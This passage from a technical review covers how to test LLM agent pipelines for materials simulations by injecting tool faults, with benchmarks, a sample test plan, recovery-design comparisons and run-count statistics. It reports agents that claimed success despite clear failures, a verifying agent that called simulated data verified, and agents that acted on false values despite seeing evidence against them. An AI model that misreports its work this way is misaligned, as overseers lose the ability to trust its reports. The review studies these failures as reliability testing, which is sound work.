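| Pattern of failures | All 5 ligands with other linkers failed, as did 3 of 9 with ethylene |
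| Treatment of failures | Each failed candidate received a penalty of 100 on every objective |
| Untested candidates | 130 of 144 ligands |
| Limit on the claims | The results can't rank the four linkers |

The report should also list best-effort results, human decisions, repairs that changed the inputs, and exclusion rules, including when the team chose them. Fei and colleagues disclose much of this, including every human intervention and the total number of DFT runs. There were 191, of which 58 were the reported production and clean-surface calculations. However, they say only that "several" simulations failed, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate.

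Code should produce these counts from the orchestrator's records. Trehan and Chopra found that their agents, which used 2025 models, repeatedly reported success despite clear failures. They traced this to the agents judging experiments by summaries written during the run instead of by the raw logs. If the orchestrator inserts the counts into the report, the model writing the text can't leave the failures out.

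## Testing a pipeline by breaking its tools

Developers can inject faults into a pipeline, such as a full disk or a damaged file sent to the parser, and compare the outcome with a known answer. The pipeline's records show only how it handled failures that have already occurred, and faults like these may not occur for months.

### Designing an injection test

The developer has to choose a fault and the call at which it fires. Kaynar and colleagues' injector triggers the fault at the first call to a chosen tool. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) can also trigger a fault at the nth call, at calls whose arguments match a pattern, or at random with a fixed seed, which makes the random faults repeatable. A fixed position makes comparisons fairer, because an agent that makes more calls would otherwise run into more faults.

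The developer also decides whether the fault persists. *Bench2Robust* (2026) blocks some tools for the whole run and can make up to 40% of calls to the other tools fail at random. It allows at most two random failures in a row on the same tool, so that an unlucky streak doesn't look like a blocked tool.

The right response to a broken tool depends on whether another route to the goal exists. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built the ToolMaze benchmark around this distinction. They generated 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools and listed every valid sequence of calls for each task. If an agent picks a different tool from a group of substitutes, the fault moves to that tool, so the agent can't avoid it by luck. If a tool is permanently broken and has no substitute, the agent passes by stopping and reporting the problem.

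Finally, the developer needs a known correct answer that the agent can't see. ToolMaze's tools look up their replies in fixed tables. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) ran agents on a real GitLab installation, a platform for software projects, and checked the final files and issues as well as the agent's report. For a simulation, the answer can come from a fault-free run that an expert has checked. A stand-in program can then replay that run's output files, so each test takes minutes instead of hours.

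### A test plan for a simulation pipeline

Suppose an expert has confirmed that water binds to the titanium dioxide surface with an energy of −0.80 eV. A small plan could contain these four tests:

| Fault | How to cause it | How long it lasts | Correct outcome | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killed job | Send signal 9 halfway through the relaxation of the surface with water | First attempt only | One restart, then −0.80 eV | A duplicate job or changed settings |
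| Truncated output file | Cut the file before the final energy and keep exit code 0 | First read only | A second read, then −0.80 eV | An intermediate energy in the result |
| Full disk | Set a storage limit that the job reaches while saving a checkpoint | Until someone frees space | The last good checkpoint survives, and a person gets a report | Endless restarts or deleted results |
| Plausible wrong energy | Make the parser add 0.30 eV to the energy of the bare surface | Every call | The pipeline corrects or withholds the binding energy | A reported −1.10 eV |

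The truncation test should also have a persistent version, in which every read and rerun produces an incomplete file and the correct outcome is "not obtained". The developer should keep the wording and position of error messages the same across tests, because Woo and colleagues found that both can change an agent's response.

The wrong-energy test is fair only if the agent has access to evidence that the value is false. In this plan, the parser returns the wrong energy, but the output file still contains the right one. If the developer changed the file too, only another calculation could expose the error.

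*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines such evidence in advance and records whether it reached the agent before the agent first used the affected information. In one test, an airline tool reports that it has changed a booking but leaves the booking as it was. Looking up the booking exposes the fault. In 44 of 1,191 faulted runs, the agent relied on a false value and also saw the evidence against it at some point. In 27 of these 44, the evidence came only after the agent had first used the value.

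The remedy depends on whether the agent saw the correct energy before reporting its result. If it never opened the output file, automatically comparing the file with the parser's number would help. If it read the correct energy and still reported −1.10 eV, the orchestrator should withhold the result.

The plan also needs runs without a fault, including one with a correct but surprising energy. Otherwise, a pipeline that rejects every result would pass the wrong-energy test.

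### Targeted repair against plain retries

Injection tests can also compare whole recovery designs. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) tested an orchestrator that classifies each failure, picks a matching repair within a recovery budget, and then checks the result. For example, it retries after a timeout but rewrites the arguments if a tool rejects them.

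Most of their evidence comes from a simulation without a language model. Five programs worked on 100 invented tasks, and each eligible step failed with a probability between 0 and 50%. The ReAct-style program imitates the usual agent loop, and full replanning discards the failed attempt and makes a new plan. The table shows the share of tasks solved:

| Design | All fault rates | Fault rates of 40–50% | One recovery attempt | Calls per task |
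|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 70.1% | 49.3% | Not tested | 1.61 |
| Plain retries | 94.5% | 86.7% | 85.3% | 2.24 |
| ReAct-style | 94.1% | 85.7% | Not tested | 3.63 |
| Full replanning | 93.8% | 85.2% | 88.2% | 3.63 |
| Targeted repair | 98.8% | 97.3% | 94.0% | 3.25 |

The figures for one recovery attempt come from a separate experiment with fault rates of 20% and 40%. With five attempts, the gap almost disappeared: targeted repair solved 100%, replanning 99.3% and plain retries 99.2%. Targeted repair is therefore most useful when each attempt takes a long time, as a ten-hour relaxation does.

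The simulation probably overstated how well plain retries work. Its random seed changed with each recovery attempt, so a fault could disappear on the next try, whereas a misspelt keyword would still be there.

In another experiment, tools sometimes returned plausible wrong outputs. Designs without a final check gave wrong answers in 13.2% to 17.6% of cases, while targeted repair with a check gave none. But the check used the tasks' own success criteria, which a real study with an unknown answer doesn't have.

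In the live part, a language model chose the tools and wrote the answers. Targeted repair, replanning and plain retries each succeeded in all 30 of their runs, so these runs don't show which of the three designs works best. In another 60 runs, the final check raised success from 29 of 30 to 30 of 30. The evidence for targeted repair therefore comes from the simulation, for which Suresh Babu and Agrawal wrote both the tasks and the faults.

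### Recovery without success

A system can recover from more faults without finishing more tasks. Sigdel and Baral tested three rule-based programs, none of them a language model, on 1,000 tasks. By their measure, the simplest program never recovered from a timeout, while the two that could repair faulty arguments recovered in 50.2% of timeout tasks. All three solved about half of the timeout tasks and 25% of tasks overall. Repairing arguments can't fix a rate limit or a denied authorisation, and none of the programs solved a task with either fault. Raising the maximum number of calls from 4 to 32 made no difference.

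Zhu and colleagues tested nine language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are no longer the strongest available. They counted a recovery if the agent retried a transient fault, found another route, or stopped where no route existed. These are the average recovery rates when the prompt warned the agent that tools might fail:

| | Transient fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
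| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong output without an error | 28% | 18% |

The warning made a large difference for some models. With transient wrong outputs, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 6.75% of tasks without the warning and 43.25% with it. Kraishan's instruction to check every result had no measurable effect. The results probably differ because Zhu and colleagues designed their wrong outputs so that common sense could expose them, such as a negative price or a count of ten for a list of two items. Common sense would not expose an energy that is off by 0.30 eV, so their completion rates are probably too high for simulations.

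Recovery advice can lower an agent's success rate. Gupta compared specific advice with a neutral reminder to take one more turn. GPT-4o mini's success rate was 57.4% with the advice and 65.7% with the reminder. In 20 matched pairs, only the run with the reminder succeeded. All 20 involved a rate limit, and each advised agent gave up without calling another tool. The agents may have given up because the advice included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked. Two other models showed no clear difference.

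In an earlier experiment with rate limits, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 21 of 48 runs without extra help, 43 with advice, 46 with the neutral reminder and 46 with one automatic retry. The reminder was an important control because comparing the advice only with the unaided agent would have made the advice look very effective.

An average can also hide runs that a recovery step spoiled. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) therefore compares outcomes from the same starting state and counts rescued and damaged runs separately.

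### Where errors enter

These tests put the fault in a tool, but many failures start elsewhere. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to the first error that led to failure. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 40 runs, the first error was a bad decision made despite adequate information, and in 25 it was a fabrication. It was a fault in a tool interface or an external system in only eight.

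The runs involved answering questions and programming, and tools may cause failures more often in simulations. Even so, a pipeline that passes every tool test can fail because of a bad plan.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one case, a verifying agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Wang and colleagues also estimated which controls could have detected and reached the error:

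| Control | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| An independent reviewer that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| Goals and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the outside world before acting | 43% |
| A rule that stops stalled runs | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated the error.

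A language model made these estimates by reading each run, and Wang and colleagues have no figures for how well they agree with human annotators' judgements. They also did not rerun the tasks with the controls in place. An injection test could do this by inserting a false premise at a known step and running the pipeline with and without the reviewer.

### Traps in measurement

Agents also fail when every tool works. With ToolMaze's standard prompt, models' success rates without faults ranged from 41.5% to 77%. Kraishan found that two fault-free runs of the same task can end differently. Developers should therefore repeat each task without a fault and compare the success rates with and without faults.

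The test software can fail as well. Wang and colleagues examined one collection of 58 runs in which a content filter stopped the orchestrator 26 times. In 25 of these cases, the software then printed a final answer that no agent had written, and the collection's labels attributed all 25 failures to an agent. Gupta instead treats the outcomes of interrupted runs as unknown and reports the range of possible results. For GPT-4.1, advice was 1.1 percentage points better than the reminder in the complete pairs, but the difference across all planned pairs could be from −4.6 to +11.1 points.

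Behaviour is harder to score than a final number. In a pilot by Wang and colleagues, language models used as annotators disagreed about how to classify errors until they received a decision tree. A study by He and colleagues found that automated analysis could detect reliance on a false value but often misidentified where that reliance began. RetryBench makes behaviour easier to score by having the model choose from five named actions.

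Fixed rules can also be used to label an agent's response to a failed tool call. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) counts another call to the same tool as a retry and a call to a different tool as a switch. These labels are reproducible, but rerunning a relaxation with a smaller mixing value would count as a retry even though it is a repair. A test for simulations should therefore compare the inputs too.

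Injected faults may also differ from real ones. Gupta chose error types that GitLab documents but invented their timing and frequency. Suppose a pipeline handles 95% of crashes and 40% of silent errors correctly. A test with equal numbers of both gives a score of 67.5%, but if crashes make up 90% of real faults, the pipeline handles 89.5% of real faults correctly. The orchestrator's logs can supply realistic frequencies for crashes, but they miss most silent errors. A real fault can also affect several jobs at once, as when a disk they all write to fills up, so the plan should include a test with several jobs running.

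### How many runs are enough

A test without a single failure doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If each run fails independently with probability p, all n runs succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with the test at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability equals 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

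| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Each design's 30 successes in Suresh Babu and Agrawal's live test are therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. Even 300 clean runs may not be enough for one step of a long pipeline, because failure rates add up across steps. Showing that a 100-step chain succeeds at least 95% of the time by testing each step separately would require an upper limit of about 0.05% on each step's failure rate, or 6,000 clean runs per step. Testing the whole chain directly would take about 60 clean runs.

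The rule requires independent runs. If a developer repeats each of 10 tasks 30 times, and success depends entirely on the task, the 300 runs contain only 10 independent results. The upper limit is then 26%, not 1%. Wang and colleagues recommend treating runs of the same task as one cluster. In Gupta's results for GPT-4o mini, a difference as large as the one between advice and the reminder would have a 1.6% probability of arising by chance if the nine tasks were independent. When Gupta grouped the tasks into their three families, the probability rose to 25%, the lowest value this test can give with three groups.

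For a simulation pipeline, testing many different materials once each is therefore better than testing a few many times. Running 300 real relaxations of ten hours each would take 3,000 hours of computing. Most tests can use replayed output instead. Real runs are needed only for faults that replay can't reproduce, such as a node that fails while dozens of processes are exchanging messages.
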